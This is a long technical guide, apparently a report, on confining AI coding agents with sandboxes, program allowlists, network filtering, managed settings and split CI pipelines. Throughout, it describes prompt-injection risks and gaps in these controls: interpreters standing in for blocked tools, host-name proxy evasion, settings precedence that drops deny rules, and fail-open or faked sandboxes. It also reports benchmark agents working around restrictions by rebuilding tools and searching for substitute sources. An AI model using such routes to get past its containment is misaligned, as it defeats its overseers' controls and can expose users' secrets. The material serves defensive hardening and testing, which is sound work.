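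The first step of the argument about interpreters doesn't hold for Rex, because Rhai isn't general-purpose in the relevant sense. Rhai code can use only the operations Rex provides. Rex suits an agent that reads logs, checks settings and restarts services, but it can't run the team's Python tests because they aren't written in Rhai.

Strands Box is closer to what a coding agent needs, since it includes one interpreter for shell commands and another for Python. According to Help Net Security's *Strands Box*, it runs the agent in a sandbox enforced by the macOS kernel and checks the agent's actions at four points: the two interpreters, a broker for connected tool servers, and a gateway for network traffic. Each checkpoint blocks an action unless a rule in the policy, which is written in a language called Dogwood, permits it.

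The checkpoints share a history of what the agent has done, so rules can depend on earlier actions. For example, a team could forbid outbound web requests after the agent has read a file of customer data. The rule would apply even if a Python script read the file and a shell command made the request. A list of programs could not express such a rule. Marc Brooker of AWS gives the example of permitting `git push` only after the tests have passed.

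The network gateway also protects credentials. The agent holds only a placeholder for each API key the team has configured, and the gateway replaces it with the real key as the request leaves. If an injected instruction made the agent send out its environment variables, the attacker would receive only placeholders for those keys. This works for web services reached through the gateway, but a program that needs the actual secret on the machine, such as a server that logs in to its database with a password, needs another solution.

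Strands Box has several limits:

- If the team grants the agent direct access to a file, the operating system controls that access, but the policy and its history don't cover it. A file that needs a history rule has to go through the interpreters instead.
- The team has to trust more code, because an interpreter is large and a mistake in it could let an action avoid the policy. Brooker acknowledges this cost. AWS wrote the code in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, and has tested it extensively.
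- At release it was a developer preview for Macs with Apple processors. Linux support was planned, so a Linux CI job couldn't yet use it.
- The rules can be difficult to read and write.

AWS has tried to reduce this last burden with Greenlight, which it released in preview in December 2026. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) explains that a language model drafts rules from a company's procedures and records, and software then uses mathematical logic to find conflicts and unintended access. Before accepting a rule change, the team can see which recorded actions it would have blocked. These checks can show that a policy has the properties the team asked for, but not that those properties are the right ones.

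The shared history also needs protection. InfoQ (2026) points out that Dogwood policies depend on a trustworthy event log, which may contain sensitive data, so an organisation has to decide how long to keep it. A team that adopts Strands Box should check that its packages run under the replacement interpreter before relying on its test results.

### Tying network destinations to programs

According to NVIDIA's *Which open-source agent sandbox enforces per-binary network allowlists to prevent data exfiltration?* (2026), each rule in its open-source sandbox, OpenShell, lists network destinations and program files. OpenShell permits a connection only if the same rule lists both the destination and the program. It refuses all other connections and records the destination, the program and the reason for the refusal.

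In the blocked-download example, the team could let Git contact GitHub and give Python no destinations. Python would still run the server's tests, but it couldn't contact the attacker or GitHub. This improves on blocking `curl` because any program without a rule gets no network access, including programs the team has never heard of.

Pairing programs with destinations is less precise when several tools share an interpreter. Python's package installer, `pip`, is itself a Python program, and npm runs in Node.js. If the rule identifies only the program file, the team has to let Python contact the package index for `pip` to work. Every other Python script in the session can then contact the index too, including one the agent has just written. The list of destinations still limits where the script can connect, but the list of programs can't distinguish the script from the installer.

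The team has two reasonable options. It can install packages before the agent starts and remove the permission afterwards. If the agent needs to install packages during its work, OpenShell can check individual requests to some web services against rules, so the team can permit only the necessary ones. Both options take some effort because someone has to find out which tools contact which addresses. NVIDIA's page is promotional and contains no measurements of the protection or the inconvenience.

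### Keeping the interpreter and confining it

Codex and Claude Code leave the project's interpreters in place and use a sandbox to make *P* smaller. The sandbox applies to everything that Python, Node.js or a newly compiled program does. This is the most practical option for ordinary software development, but its value depends on the sandbox's defaults. OpenAI has explained its choice of defaults in some detail.

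#### The defaults in Codex

OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes the built-in profile for version-controlled projects. Each default is a compromise between protection and getting work done.

| Default | OpenAI's reason | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Commands can write in the project folder, but not to Git's internal folder or Codex's settings | The agent can edit code without asking about each change | Harmful changes to the project or its installed packages |
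| Commands can read most files that the account can read | Compilers and build tools need libraries and settings from elsewhere on the machine | Reading secrets stored outside the project |
| Commands have no network access | Blocks direct uploads, even of data that the agent can read | Harm on the machine itself, while installing dependencies needs extra permission |

Broad read access is safe only while the network is off. If a team turns on the network so that the agent can install packages, a script may be able to read a secret and send it out. The team should restrict network destinations at the same time, and preferably block access to the folders that hold credentials. In its account of running Codex internally, OpenAI describes a similar policy for its own staff, which allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

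OpenAI's *Agent internet access* says that in the cloud version of Codex, setup scripts can use the internet to prepare the environment, and the agent then starts with internet access off by default. This restriction has little effect on a project whose dependencies don't change during the task. If the agent needs to add a dependency, someone has to permit the necessary address or run the setup again.

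OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions remain possible within these limits. For example, code the agent writes inside the sandbox may later run outside it. An agent could alter one of the project's installed packages, and the developer's editor might then run that package automatically with the developer's full permissions. Git often ignores the folder where packages are installed, so the change might not appear in a review. OpenAI relies partly on training the model not to do this, but training can't guarantee that it won't.

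NVIDIA's red team recommends putting the entire editor in the sandbox, along with everything it starts. This takes more work than confining only the agent's commands and may break some extensions. A team that doesn't want to do this can reinstall dependencies from a trusted source before running the project outside the sandbox, and turn off editor features that automatically run code from the project folder.

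#### Differences in Claude Code

Claude Code uses the same approach, with Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Its network traffic goes through a proxy that runs outside the sandbox and allows only approved destinations. According to Anthropic, no destinations are approved at first, and Claude Code prompts the developer when a command needs a new one.

The proxy relies on the host name that the program supplies and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. Anthropic warns that hostile code may therefore be able to reach hosts that aren't permitted, and that a broad permission, such as one for all of GitHub, can let the code send data to an attacker. Organisations that need a stronger restriction can supply their own proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic, but they must then manage its certificates and protect the data it can read.

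Credentials can also enter the sandbox through environment variables, which are named values that a process passes to its children. Claude Code's sandboxed commands inherit these variables by default, including any passwords or tokens in them. Blocking access to a credential file doesn't protect a token that is also stored in a variable. Anthropic provides a setting that removes its own credentials and those of cloud providers, but a project's other secrets, such as a database password, may need to be handled separately.

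File and network restrictions depend on each other. Without network restrictions, a script can send out any secret it can read, and without file restrictions, it can alter a program that later runs with network access. Excluding even one command from Claude Code's sandbox can weaken both, because that command runs without either restriction.

#### Running commands somewhere else

Another approach is to run commands in a separate environment. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents three prototypes from the software company Prime Radiant that make Claude Code, Codex or another agent, Pi, run every command in a Linux sandbox. The sandbox can access only the folders and network hosts that the developer chooses. One prototype uses WebAssembly, a format for running code in a confined environment, while the others use Apple's containers and a virtual machine, a simulated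 computer with its own operating system.

With a separate environment, the developer lists the folders that the agent may read instead of the secrets that it mustn't. OpenAI chose not to do this for the Codex sandbox because many developers have customised their laptops over years, and reproducing that setup in a container can take a lot of work. Some tools also have to run on the original machine. Separate environments are most attractive for projects with a reproducible setup, since the team has already done most of this work. Any sandbox strict enough to matter will make some tasks fail, as the trials in *Permission Denied* showed.

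### Why block programs at all?

An agent that can run Python can do what `curl` does, so blocking only `curl` is nearly pointless against an attacker who can dictate the agent's code. But program restrictions are still useful in some ways even when the agent has alternatives.

These restrictions reduce accidents, as the short denylist for `.env` files did. Gregory expects Claude Code to propose a plain download command more often than a build command altered to do the same thing, but he found no good way to measure the difference. His expectation is reasonable when the agent makes a mistake, but much less so when it is under prompt injection.

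Program restrictions also produce useful alerts. If a session should only run tests, an attempt to start a deployment tool deserves attention whether or not the block succeeds. Alerts are most useful for programs that legitimate work almost never starts. A rule against `curl` in a project whose setup scripts use it would produce alerts every day, and people would soon ignore them. Network records can show whether the agent found another way to connect. If the kernel blocks `curl` and Python contacts the same address a minute later, someone should look at the session, even though the agent may only have been trying to finish its task.

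The case for blocking a program is strongest when the program can do more than the agent's own process, as `sudo` can. Python can't gain the same privileges by running the same code, because they come from how the system treats the `sudo` file. Blocking `sudo` therefore works even if Python stays available, provided that no similar helper remains. Docker's privileges come instead from its background service, so a team that blocks the `docker` command also has to stop the agent's processes from contacting that service.

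The same test applies to tools that hold credentials. If a cloud tool keeps its token in a file the agent can read, the agent can still read the token with Python after the tool is blocked, so the team has to move or protect the file. If the operating system releases the token only to that tool, blocking the tool prevents the agent from using the token through it.

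## Setting up restrictions on developer workstations

A developer needs programs for deploying releases and logging in to servers, while an agent fixing a test on the same workstation needs little more than Git, a shell, Python and Node.js. Before writing any rules, a team has to decide which processes the rules will cover: all processes on the machine, those running under a separate account for the agent, or only the agent's process and its descendants.

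### Choosing the scope

App Control policies on Windows apply to a device, whoever is using it, although an administrator can assign different policies to different groups, according to Microsoft's *Manage approved apps for Windows devices with App Control for Business policy*. A policy therefore restricts the developer as well as the agent. The benefit is that it also covers programs the agent doesn't start itself, such as one that the agent leaves in the project folder and the developer's editor later runs.

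A strict allowlist for the whole machine suits few developers. Microsoft considers one fairly easy to manage on machines that do the same work every day, such as kiosks. For company laptops where people install their own software, it describes a looser policy that allows programs if they are signed, come from the company's deployment service, are in folders only administrators can write to, or have a good reputation. This policy would keep out a lot of malware, but it would probably allow most of the tools an agent could misuse.

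#### A separate account

Hazmat is an open-source tool that runs Claude Code, Codex and other agents under their own account on the developer's machine. According to Help Net Security's *Hazmat*, the agent gets its own home folder and shares only the project folder the developer selects. The agent can't reach the developer's SSH keys or cloud credentials, whichever program it uses. On macOS, Hazmat backs up the project, builds a sandbox policy for the session, switches to the agent's account and starts the agent with a firewall rule already in force. Before launch, the developer can run a command that lists what the agent will be able to read, write and contact.

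Hazmat's initial setup takes about ten minutes, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms. Hazmat includes a demonstration that turns off the network, writes a file in a throwaway project and tries to read a private key from the developer's real home folder. The write should work and the read should fail. The demonstration is worth running on every machine, because Hazmat's claim to be verified covers only a formal specification of its containment design. The installed program can still have bugs, as Help Net Security points out.

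The main drawback on a Mac is that graphical programs don't work in the agent's account. Code of Honor's *Sandboxing all the way down*, which introduces a similar tool called sandvault, explains that macOS ties windows to the user who owns the login session. An agent under another account therefore can't run the iOS Simulator or open a visible browser to test a web page. It also can't normally use tools in the developer's home folder, so someone has to install second copies.

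A separate account changes which files a program can reach, but it doesn't restrict which programs can start. To restrict those, the team needs a control that can apply different rules to different accounts, such as fapolicyd on Linux.

#### Only the agent's processes

Nono and cplt run the agent under the developer's account but restrict its process and everything it starts, using Landlock on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. According to Help Net Security's *Nono*, Nono's limits stay in place until the process ends. On Windows, Nono works only inside the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL2), which runs a Linux kernel.

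Nono can also give each tool its own file access, network access and stand-in credential, all of which expire when the tool call finishes. A proxy replaces the stand-in with the real credential in outgoing requests, as with Strands Box's placeholders. A deployment tool could then use a cloud key that is unavailable to the test runner in the same session.

By default, cplt blocks `.env` files, SSH keys and most cloud credentials, and it removes most environment variables before the agent starts. This protects the team's database password without any configuration, but it also breaks every test that reads the password from the `.env` file. A separate test database, with a password that nobody minds losing, solves this better than an exception. navikt lists other work that stops until the developer changes a setting:

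- Packages that need to run a script during installation may fail.
- The agent can't connect to servers on the same machine, such as the front end's development server.
- Docker doesn't work, and neither does signing commits.

Git over SSH doesn't work either, and for that navikt recommends switching to HTTPS.

The defaults also leave some gaps. The agent can contact any public host over HTTPS, although a stricter preset limits it to approved domains. If the developer has set a GitHub token, it passes into the session. cplt has an optional guard for Git and GitHub commands. navikt calls this guard a "soft barrier" against accidents and advises teams to protect important branches on the server as well. cplt restricts only agents that start through it. Its installer can redirect the `copilot` command in the developer's shell, but an agent that starts from an editor's menu doesn't go through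 that shell.

| Scope | What it covers | What the developer gives up | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole machine | Every process, including those that the developer's editor starts | Every blocked program | Any difference between the agent and the developer |
| Separate account | Everything that runs under the agent's account | Graphical programs in the agent's session, and a shared set of tools | Code from the project that the developer runs later |
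| Agent's processes | The agent and its descendants | Very little outside the session | Code that the developer runs later, and agents that start without the wrapper |

For most developers, limits on the agent's processes are the best place to start, because they barely restrict the developer and one person can try them in an afternoon. A separate account for the agent is worth the extra effort on a laptop with access to live systems. Machine-wide rules work well for blocking the few programs that nobody on the team needs.

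### Keeping the rules in place

A restriction does little good if the agent can edit it or a developer in a hurry can switch it off. Companies therefore deploy the important settings centrally and store them where ordinary accounts can't change them.

According to Anthropic's *Managed settings*, an administrator can set a policy for Claude Code by putting a file in a system folder, delivering the policy through device-management software, or having Claude Code fetch it from a server. Managed values override the developer's and the project's settings, except in a few cases where a stricter local value still applies. Some of these locations are not protected. Under WSL, for instance, users can write to the folder that holds the Linux policy file.

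Users can't remove a denial set by an administrator, but they can sometimes add permissions that override it. The University of Vermont warns that users can widen what sandboxed commands may read, because Claude Code merges the lists from every settings level and a permission to read overrides a denial. Anthropic provides a setting that makes Claude Code accept only the administrator's list of readable paths, and similar settings for network domains and permission rules. Administrators should also disable bypass mode, which Anthropic says skips permission prompts.

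When there are several managed policies, Claude Code by default uses the highest-ranked source that sets anything and ignores most of what the others contain, without a warning. For example, if the security team puts forty deny rules in a file on every laptop and another department then sets a single preference on the server, the deny rules stop applying because the server outranks the file. The `/status` command shows which source is in force and which ones Claude Code skipped. An administrator can make Claude Code merge the sources instead, but merging also adds their allow rules, so it is safe only if administrators control every source.

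OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes between requirements, which Codex users can't override, and managed defaults, which they can change during a session. Limits on what the agent may do belong in the requirements. Command rules in the requirements can forbid a command or prompt for approval, but they can't allow one. This restriction is sensible because an allow rule in Codex lets a command run outside the sandbox.

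Codex can fetch requirements from OpenAI's servers, but if the fetch fails and the machine has no valid saved copy, Codex runs without them. A company can reduce this risk by also placing a requirements file on each machine, which Codex uses for any field that the server's version leaves unset. On native Windows, a managed rule against reading certain files applies to Codex's own file tools but not to its shell commands, so secrets on those machines need another form of protection.

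Projects can have their own rules. In cplt, a file in the repository can add restrictions, which apply immediately, and propose permissions, which each developer has to approve. cplt reads the committed version of the file, so the agent's uncommitted edits have no effect. A person should still review changes to the file before anyone commits or merges them.

All of these protections work only if the agent has no administrator rights, because an agent with those rights could replace the policy file or stop the software that enforces it. Many developers use an administrator account all day, and any agent they run from it has the same rights. Developers should work under a standard account and keep a second one for installing software. Where that isn't practical, the sandbox should at least prevent the agent's session from gaining privileges.

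### Programs that developers build themselves

An allowlist for the whole machine usually blocks a program that a developer has just compiled, because nobody has approved its content hash and it has no publisher's signature. This problem is less common for a team that uses Python and Node.js than for one that writes Rust, but the Python and Node.js team may still have a small compiled helper.

Santa uses compiler rules to allow programs that developers build locally. An administrator marks a build tool as a compiler and turns on transitive allowlisting. Santa then creates an allow rule for each macOS binary the tool writes. According to North Pole Security, each allow rule lasts six months and works only on the machine that built the program.

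The compiler rule has to name the last program that writes to the finished file, which is often not the compiler. North Pole Security's *Transitive Allowlisting* recommends watching file events during a build to find it. In Apple's Xcode, the last program to write may be the linker, which joins the compiled parts, or the tool that signs the result. *Transitive Allowlisting* warns that a compiler rule for the signing tool could allow any binary, because the tool can re-sign programs it didn't build. North Pole Security's promotional page *Execution Rules* lists the signing tool among those that work "out of the box" and omits the warning.

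A compiler rule allows any program the agent compiles, including hostile ones. If an injected instruction leads the agent to write a hostile program, the approved linker produces it and Santa keeps allowing it to run for up to six months after the session ends. Only the sandbox then limits what the program can reach. The team should never mark Python or Node.js as a compiler, for the same reason that Node.js makes a poor managed installer.

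Windows' managed-installer trust is designed for software that the company deploys. Microsoft calls it a heuristic with weaker guarantees than explicit rules, and notes that if an installer opens the new application when it finishes, Windows also trusts the files that the application creates during that first run. A team could designate a compiler as a managed installer, but the compiler would run under the developer's standard account, which can undermine the policy, as with npm. If several people need a program, it is safer to build it centrally and sign it with the company's certificate.

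### A staged rollout for one team

Suppose twelve developers maintain the Python server and Node.js front end on company Macs. They use Claude Code, and the company manages Santa through Workshop. A platform engineer looks after the laptops, and a security lead owns the policy. This team is an illustration, and other teams should set their own figures and time limits.

#### Record

For the first two weeks, Santa runs in Monitor mode and records unknown programs. Workshop's label for Claude Code sessions lets the team distinguish programs run by the agent from those run by developers. On Windows, App Control's audit mode works similarly, but it stores its records on each machine, so someone has to collect them.

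The logs should contain entries from all twelve laptops, with Git, Python and Node.js in nearly every agent session. A laptop with no entries suggests that recording has failed there. The logs are also incomplete if they cover no release or dependency upgrade, because the allowlist would then lack the programs those jobs need. If recording badly slows a build on a laptop, the platform engineer can exempt that laptop for one day.

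#### Classify

The team then goes through the programs and decides what to do with each. Part of its list might look like this:

| Program | Starts in agent sessions | Starts by developers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python and Node.js | 41,000 | 18,000 | Allow, inside the sandbox |
| Git | 9,200 | 6,100 | Allow, with approval before a push |
| `curl` | 310 | 540 | Allow until the setup script no longer needs it |
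| Cloud deployment tool | 14 | 220 | Block in agent sessions only |
| Disk-formatting tool | 0 | 0 | Block for everyone |
| Unknown binary in a cache folder | 62 | 35 | Find out what installed it |

After this stage, almost every program launch in the logs should come from a program that has an owner and a decision on whether to allow it. The easiest way to fail is to approve every program that appeared, since a laptop may already contain unwanted software. For this reason, Microsoft recommends turning on App Control before anyone installs applications. For machines already in use, it describes scanning each one and allowing whatever is there, which keeps people working but also allows any unwanted programs already installed. The security lead can leave an unidentified program allowed for two weeks while someone investigates it.

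#### Block a few confirmed programs

The team first blocks the disk-formatting tool on every laptop and the deployment tool in agent sessions. Santa enforces block rules even in Monitor mode, so the team can keep recording everything else. On Windows, the team can do the same by enforcing a blocklist while running an allowlist in audit mode.

The platform engineer tries the rules on two laptops first. A harmless use of the deployment tool, such as printing its version, should fail in an agent session and work in the developer's own terminal. Santa can show a custom message whenever it blocks a program. The message should say whom to ask and what to use instead.

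In a good week, the logs show a few blocked attempts to run a program, and someone can explain each one. If tests start failing for no obvious reason, a test may depend on a blocked program. Repeated attempts by the agent to run a blocked program also need investigating. The team lead can approve an exception for a single task, and the exception expires the same day.

#### Widen

The team now moves two laptops at a time from Monitor mode to Lockdown, in which Santa blocks unknown programs. Any compiler rules have to be in place beforehand, or the first local build will fail. Developers whose agents read material from outsiders should go first, because they gain the most.

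The number of blocks should rise for a few days after each move and then fall, perhaps to fewer than one per developer per week. If it doesn't fall, the allowlist may be missing a common program, or hash rules may stop matching after every update. A sudden drop to zero can mean that developers have started running the agent somewhere else.

When Santa blocks a program that a developer needs, Workshop can send the developer's request to a designated approver. According to North Pole Security's *Execution Rules*, Workshop also checks each program with malware-scanning services. A clean result isn't enough for approval, because the deployment tool would also pass. For this team, the platform engineer approves new programs for up to 30 days, and the security lead must also approve any that can publish or deploy.

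Workshop also lets a developer leave Lockdown temporarily, which helps with difficult installations. It records the exit and restores Lockdown when a timer runs out. Thirty minutes is enough for most installations. During that time, unknown programs can run for the agent as well as the developer, so the developer should close any agent session first.

#### Review exceptions

The security lead and the platform engineer review the exceptions once a month. Each exception needs a named owner, a reason and an end date. Workshop's audit log records who created or changed a rule and why, and newer versions of Workshop can enforce the end date. North Pole Security describes rules that allow a program to run only between two set times and can close the program when that period ends.

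The team should check the logs to confirm that expired exceptions no longer have any effect and that somebody still uses the remaining ones. It can remove an exception that nobody has used for a month. If the team has renewed an exception three times, the program probably belongs on the permanent allowlist, or the rule that blocks it is wrong. The security lead can renew an exception for at most 90 days. An exception that lets the agent run an interpreter outside the sandbox should have a much shorter limit, because it removes most of the protection while it lasts.

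#### Roll back

A rule will eventually stop the whole team from working, so the platform engineer keeps the previous policy ready and practises restoring it while only a few blocks are in force. Returning the laptops to Monitor mode lets unknown programs run again but doesn't lift explicit block rules, so if one of those caused the problem, the engineer has to remove it separately. Workshop normally updates laptops every ten minutes but can push an urgent change sooner.

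Rolling back on Windows can take more work. If an administrator turns off the managed-installer policy, it stays on machines that already have it, and programs keep their tags. Microsoft also warns that turning the feature on can prevent Windows from starting if an older AppLocker policy is present, so it is safer to test it on a spare machine first.

After a rollback, the unwanted blocks should stop on every laptop while the recording continues. A laptop that still blocks the program may be offline or may not have received the change. The engineer on duty can roll back a rule for up to 24 hours without approval, because waiting for approval would keep twelve people idle. The security lead must agree to any extension and set a date for trying the corrected rule on two laptops again.

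## Setting up and testing restrictions in CI jobs

The team with the Python server and the Node.js front end now also wants to run an agent in CI. When somebody reports a bug, a job starts the agent, which looks for the cause and proposes a fix. Most of the job is the same every time, so an allowlist is much easier to write and maintain for it than for the team's laptops.

### Why an allowlist suits a repeatable job

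A CI job often starts from an image, a stored copy of a system with its programs already installed. Jobs that start from the same image have the same program files, so the content hashes, which need constant upkeep on a laptop, change only when the team rebuilds the image. The rebuild can generate the new list of hashes automatically. The team can record which programs run in a few trial jobs, as in the workstation rollout, and keep the list of allowed programs in version control, where a colleague reviews every addition.

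The agent's own step varies more. GitHub distinguishes conventional workflows, whose steps are fixed, from workflows where an agent interprets plain-language instructions and chooses which tools to call. The list of allowed programs also has to include Python and Node.js, because the tests run in them, and probably a shell. With those interpreters available, the job also needs limits on files, network access and secrets.

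Rules that ask for approval need extra care in CI. According to GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools*, the company's command-line agent approves tool calls automatically in headless mode (without a person at the terminal). A rule that asks a developer for approval on a laptop can therefore allow the program to run without approval in CI if the team copies the rule unchanged.

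### Dividing the pipeline

If one job installs the packages, runs the agent, tests the result and publishes it, the agent may have both the network access needed for installing and the token needed for publishing. An instruction hidden in the bug report could then get the agent to use both. The team can avoid this by splitting the pipeline (the sequence of jobs) into four stages, each on a fresh machine.

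| Stage | Programs | Network access | Secrets | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency installation | Python with `pip`, Node.js with npm, and a compiler if a package needs one | The Python and npm package registries | None, or a read-only token for a private registry | The installed packages |
| Agent work | The agent, a shell, Git, Python, Node.js and the test runners | The model service | None that the agent's processes can read | A proposed change |
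| Testing | Python, Node.js, the test runners and a test database | None outside the job | A throwaway database password | Test results and, after review, a finished package |
| Publishing | The upload tool and whatever it depends on | The registry that receives the release | The publishing token | The release |

Some packages run scripts while they install, so the installation stage runs code from outsiders and shouldn't hold any valuable secrets. The testing stage runs code the agent has just written, so the team should trust that stage no more than it trusts the agent. The testing stage should take its packages from the installation stage, not from the agent's machine, where the agent could have changed the test runner.

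The publishing stage needs the shortest list of allowed programs and the most care. After a person reviews and merges the agent's change, the testing stage builds the package from the merged code without access to the publishing token, and the publishing stage only uploads the finished file. If the publishing stage ran the project's build commands, any code in the project could read the token. The stages also shouldn't share a writable cache, because a file the agent left there could reach the publishing stage.

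GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system for running Copilot, Codex or Claude Code in GitHub's CI service, uses a similar division. In its strict mode, the agent has no secrets, can use GitHub's own tools only for reading, and can contact only approved addresses. It saves its proposed changes as files. GitHub then checks them for signs of an attack, and a separate job with narrow permissions applies the kinds of change that the workflow declares. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), strict mode is the default, and one of its principles is not to trust agents with secrets. The agent still has to log in to a model service, but according to InfoQ (2026), proxies and gateways outside the agent's container handle such credentials.

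The separation covers only the parts that GitHub designed. Custom steps and integrations need their own review, because a team could easily undo the separation by adding a step that puts a cloud key where the agent can read it.

### Minimal images

A CI job can't run a program that isn't in its image until something installs it, so the choice of image already works as a rough allowlist. A minimal image leaves out whatever the job doesn't need, which often includes shells, package managers and compilers.

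| Removed from the image | What this prevents | What may stop working |
|---|---|---|
| Shell | Running shell scripts and chains of commands | Most agents, and CI steps written as shell commands |
| Package manager | Adding programs with one familiar command | Setup steps that install missing tools |
| Compiler | Turning source code into a new binary | Packages that compile parts of themselves during installation |

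The publishing stage benefits most because it has no agent and needs few programs. Once the team has installed everything in advance, it can usually remove the compilers and system package manager from the agent stage, but that stage rarely works without a shell.

Removing too much can make the agent's work worse without stopping it. GitLab's *ci*, a proposed change to a project written in Go, describes an agent in an image without the Go tools. The agent couldn't build, test or check its code, but it committed changes anyway. One contained a formatting error that the project's linter would have caught, and a reviewer had to copy the linter's output into a comment and ask the agent to fix it. GitLab says its default image, which is built on a Red Hat base called "Minimal", now includes Go, Node.js, Python, Ruby and Java, so an agent can use any of five language runtimes.

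Small custom images often need programs added back. GitLab's *Configure images for flow execution* adds Git and `curl` to an image based on Alpine, a very small version of Linux, and warns that the agent's tools may need other utilities. Running a job without administrator rights can also break it. GitLab's feature request *Support custom images that run as non-root users in agent-config.yml* describes jobs that can fail during setup because the system copies the repository as root but runs the job under an ordinary account, which doesn't own the folder.

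An agent can also replace some of what the team removed. *Permission Denied* used the Boundary-Bench framework, which made the system folders read-only but let agents write in their workspace. It attributes 97% of the added cost in 200 restricted runs of two tasks to agents working around obstacles, by rebuilding tools from source or finding substitute data. In another task, the allowlist left out the usual download sites for the statistical language R, so agents tried one site after another until they found the package in an approved operating-system repository. These agents were only trying to finish their work, but an injected instruction could make an agent use the same workarounds to cause harm.

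A minimal image protects the job only as long as nothing can add programs to it. Blocking access to package registries while the agent works removes the easiest source of new programs. Where the project allows it, making the agent's writable folders non-executable also stops new binaries from running, but not new scripts.

### GitLab's Duo sandbox

GitLab's Duo Agent Platform runs agents in CI jobs called flows. Each flow runs inside Anthropic Sandbox Runtime (SRT), which limits file and network access but has no list of permitted programs. The image determines which programs are available when the job starts.

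According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, a flow can write in its working directory and in `/tmp`, the folder for temporary files. It can't read the account's SSH keys or change the sandbox's own settings. Processes inside the sandbox receive only the environment variables that the platform and Git need. But the list of blocked reads is short, so the flow could still read a password file elsewhere in the image or repository.

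By default, a flow can contact only its own machine, the host that runs its container, the GitLab instance and the Duo service. Nobody can remove these four destinations, so any service on the container's host that accepts connections from the job needs its own protection. The project can approve more domains or turn on a recommended list of well over a hundred, which covers package registries, development tools and general file-storage services. GitLab warns that a flow could use some of these domains to send data out.

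An administrator can decide whether projects may approve domains themselves. In flexible mode, GitLab adds a project's approved and denied domains to the administrator's lists. In strict mode, a project can still deny domains, but GitLab ignores any it tries to approve. GitLab reads the project's settings from `agent-config.yml` on the default branch only, according to GitLab's *Agent configuration file syntax*. An agent that edits the file on its own branch can't loosen its restrictions until somebody merges the change.

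#### The setup script

A project can also use `agent-config.yml` to set commands that run before the agent starts, for example to install dependencies. GitLab's *Configure flow execution* explains that this setup script runs before the sandbox applies. In the default image, it also runs as root.

The script can read credentials that belong to the person who triggered the flow. These include that person's access token, a Git password and a service token, according to GitLab's *Security considerations for flow execution*. Anyone who can change the script on the default branch can therefore run commands with a colleague's access. GitLab recommends blocking direct pushes to that branch and requiring trusted reviewers to approve changes to the file.

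Reviewing the file isn't always enough. GitLab's example setup script installs a project's Python packages, and a compromised package could run code during installation, while those tokens are present. The example combines two of the stages that the pipeline above keeps apart. It is safer to install the packages in an earlier job without these credentials and store them in the image, so that the setup script has little or nothing to do.

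#### When the sandbox can't start

The sandbox for a GitLab flow needs SRT in the image and permission to create namespaces, a Linux feature that gives processes their own view of the system's users and files. If either is missing, the flow by default still runs, but without the sandbox, and writes a warning in the job log. None of the file or network rules then apply, and the flow can contact any address its machine can reach.

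One security measure can disable another. GitLab offers a hardened image that runs under an ordinary account, and its sandbox works only if the host lets ordinary accounts create namespaces. Some administrators block this to reduce the risk from kernel flaws. On such a host, the hardened image would by default run the agent without a sandbox.

GitLab says it fails open by default so that flows keep working when a team changes its image or machines. This default suits CI poorly because people seldom read the log of a job that succeeded, so they may not notice that it ran without restrictions. Stopping a CI job is also less disruptive than stopping an agent on a laptop, which would interrupt a developer.

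GitLab 19.6 introduced a setting called "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable", which makes the job fail instead. The owner of a top-level group can turn it on for every project in the group, and an administrator can for a whole GitLab installation. A project's `agent-config.yml` can't turn it off.

The setting checks only that the job contains a command named `srt`, and a project with a custom image or setup script controls which program that command runs. GitLab says the setting can't guarantee isolation in such projects. A group can reduce this risk by reviewing changes to images and setup scripts, and by adding a firewall on the machines that run the jobs. The firewall still works if the sandbox is missing or fake, provided that the job can't change the firewall.

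### Command and network limits in GitHub's agents

Copilot cloud agent, which works on assigned tasks in GitHub's CI service, has a firewall that is on by default. The firewall allows the hosts that Copilot needs, plus a recommended allowlist of package registries, operating-system repositories, container registries and a few other services. GitLab has a similar list but leaves it off by default. GitHub's default lets the agent download dependencies without any setup, but it also lets the agent bring in new programs and contact more hosts.

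Repository administrators can approve additional addresses. An entry can cover a domain and all its subdomains, or only one path on one host, which is safer when a service has many unrelated customers. According to GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026), since April 2026 an organisation can also set these rules for all its repositories and stop individual repositories from adding addresses.

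When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request with the address and the command that tried to reach it. Reviewers are therefore more likely to see this warning than GitLab's warning about a missing sandbox, which appears only in the job log.

The firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its Bash tool, not setup steps or connected tool servers. A tool server with broad network access could therefore send data to an address that the agent's own commands can't reach. GitHub also warns that sophisticated attacks may get around the firewall.

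GitHub Agentic Workflows has tighter limits. GitHub describes a network firewall, a proxy that keeps the login token away from the agent, separate containers for tool servers, and explicit permission for each tool. An older GitHub page, *Security Best Practices*, describes an allowlist for shell commands with explicit entries only. The team would still have to add its test runners and interpreters to that list.

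GitLab's limits on the agent's actions are broader. They apply to a whole tool, so they can't allow one shell command and refuse another. Since version 19.1, GitLab has offered these limits as a beta feature that can allow a tool, deny it or ask a person first. By default, it allows tools that read and asks about tools that write or delete. A project can make its group's rules stricter but not looser.

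| | GitLab Duo flows | Copilot cloud agent | GitHub Agentic Workflows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package registries | Closed by default | Open by default | Depends on the workflow's allowlist |
| Outside the network limits | The setup script | Setup steps and tool servers | Custom steps need separate review |
| Control over actions | Allow, ask or deny for each tool, in beta | The firewall checks addresses, not commands | Explicit lists of tools and commands |
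| Who can permit more addresses | The project, unless an administrator forbids it | Repository administrators, unless the organisation forbids it | Whoever can change the workflow |

Agentic Workflows is the best fit for a team on GitHub whose agent reads bug reports from strangers. Copilot's firewall is easier to adopt and is probably adequate if the agent reads only the team's own reports and the setup steps hold no valuable secrets.

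### Testing the restrictions before the agent starts

A job may not behave as the team intended when writing its configuration file, as GitLab's fallback demonstrates. Boundary-Bench therefore tests every sandbox with three kinds of small automated checks, called probes. Direct probes try prohibited actions, which should fail. Adversarial probes try to get around a restriction and should also fail. Enablement probes do permitted work and should succeed.

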